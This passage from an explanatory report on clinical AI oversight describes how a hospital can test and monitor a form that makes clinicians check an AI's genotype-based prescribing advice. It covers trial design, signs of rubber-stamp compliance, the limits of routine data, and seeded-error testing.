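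The trial software should also time every case. In the UF Health study, physicians took a median of 1.7 minutes to order a drug and deal with the alert in their first scenario and 1.5 minutes in their second. If the form added two minutes per case, 1,000 cases would take about 33 extra hours. That is about 11 hours for each wrong prescription prevented if 2% of the advice is wrong, and about 44 minutes if 30% is wrong.

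Researchers should analyse everyone they randomized, including people who give up partway through. Excluding dropouts could make the form look more effective than it is, as may have happened in the radiotherapy checklist study. The researchers should also decide in advance what result would justify using the form. A hospital might require fewer commission errors, less total harm as graded by the specialists, and a median time below three minutes. Without such a rule, researchers might be tempted to judge the form by whichever outcome improved.

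### Signs of empty compliance

After launch, nearly every form will be complete because the software won't let prescribers continue until they fill it in. The completion rate is therefore almost useless for judging whether anyone is checking. Three other signs are more useful, though each can also appear when prescribers are checking properly.

| Sign | What to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
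| Completion in seconds | Times far below those in the simulation | The reviewer opened the report earlier |
| Copied text | The same reason for many patients, or a genotype entered without opening the report | Many patients have the same genotype and need the same drug |
| Near-total acceptance | Hundreds of forms with no rejection | The advice was right |

Page logs make the first two signs much more informative. A pharmacist who completes a form in ten seconds after spending five minutes in the laboratory report has probably done the check, while one who enters a genotype in ten seconds without opening the report that day probably copied it from somewhere else. The strongest evidence of copying is a form that repeats the AI's mistake when the laboratory report shows a different result.

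Near-total acceptance is harder to interpret. If 98% of the advice is right, a perfect reviewer has a 13% chance of seeing no errors in 100 forms and so accepting them all. The chance of accepting every form falls below 5% only after about 150 forms. A reviewer who handles 20 a week would need nearly two months to reach that number, and even then, accepting every form would only suggest a problem.

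Strange entries may also mean that the form is confusing. One physician in the UF Health study was unsure what comment to enter in the alert, and others did not realise that comments were optional. A hospital should watch a few staff use the form before blaming them for the entries.

These signs also become less reliable once they are targets. Reviewers can leave the form open while they do something else if managers criticise fast reviews, and some may reject good advice to look independent if managers question high acceptance. It is safer to use the signs to choose which forms to examine and whom to talk to, and to judge the form by the prescriptions.

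### Why routine data are not enough

Ordinary records contain too few errors to show whether the form works. A hospital's AI might give 1,000 recommendations a year, 20 of them wrong. If clinicians follow 50% of the wrong ones without the form and 35% with it, commission errors would fall from ten a year to seven, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

To detect the fall reliably, the hospital would need about 167 wrong recommendations before introducing the form and 167 after. At a 2% error rate, that means about 8,350 recommendations in each period, which would take more than eight years per period to collect. Somebody would also have to check all 16,700 against the patients' records, because the count would otherwise miss errors that nobody noticed.

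Patient outcomes are even less informative. In TAILOR-PCI, a large trial of genotype-guided treatment, 5.9% of conventionally treated patients had a heart attack, stroke or related event within 12 months. At that rate, seven patients on the wrong drug would average fewer than one such event a year between them. A year without strokes or blocked stents would therefore be weak evidence that the reviewers had caught the AI's errors.

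After launch, the hospital can keep testing reviewers with seeded errors, using invented patients in a training copy of the record. It should never put deliberately wrong advice in a real patient's record, where another doctor might act on it before anyone removed it. If ten reviewers each saw three seeded errors every three months, the hospital would have 30 decisions to assess per round. If reviewers followed 35% of the errors, the margin of uncertainty would be at least plus or minus 17 percentage points. The hospital could therefore detect a large decline in checking, but not a small one. Pooling results over a year, or with other hospitals that use the same form, would narrow the margin.

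Two kinds of routine data are still worth collecting. The hospital can log every disagreement between the AI and the genotype lookup to measure how often the AI misreads results, whether or not a clinician notices. A pharmacist who has not seen the AI's advice can also work out the right prescription for a random sample of patients. Comparing these prescriptions with the AI's advice also reveals errors of context, such as the one involving the woman's stroke. The hospital can use both kinds of data to estimate the AI's error rate, which it needs to judge whether the form still does more good than harm.

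The hospital should repeat the seeded-error test whenever the model, the guideline or the form changes. An upgrade might stop the AI from misreading genotypes but not from missing strokes described only in letters. The genotype item would then take up time and catch few errors, while the question about past strokes would be as useful as before.
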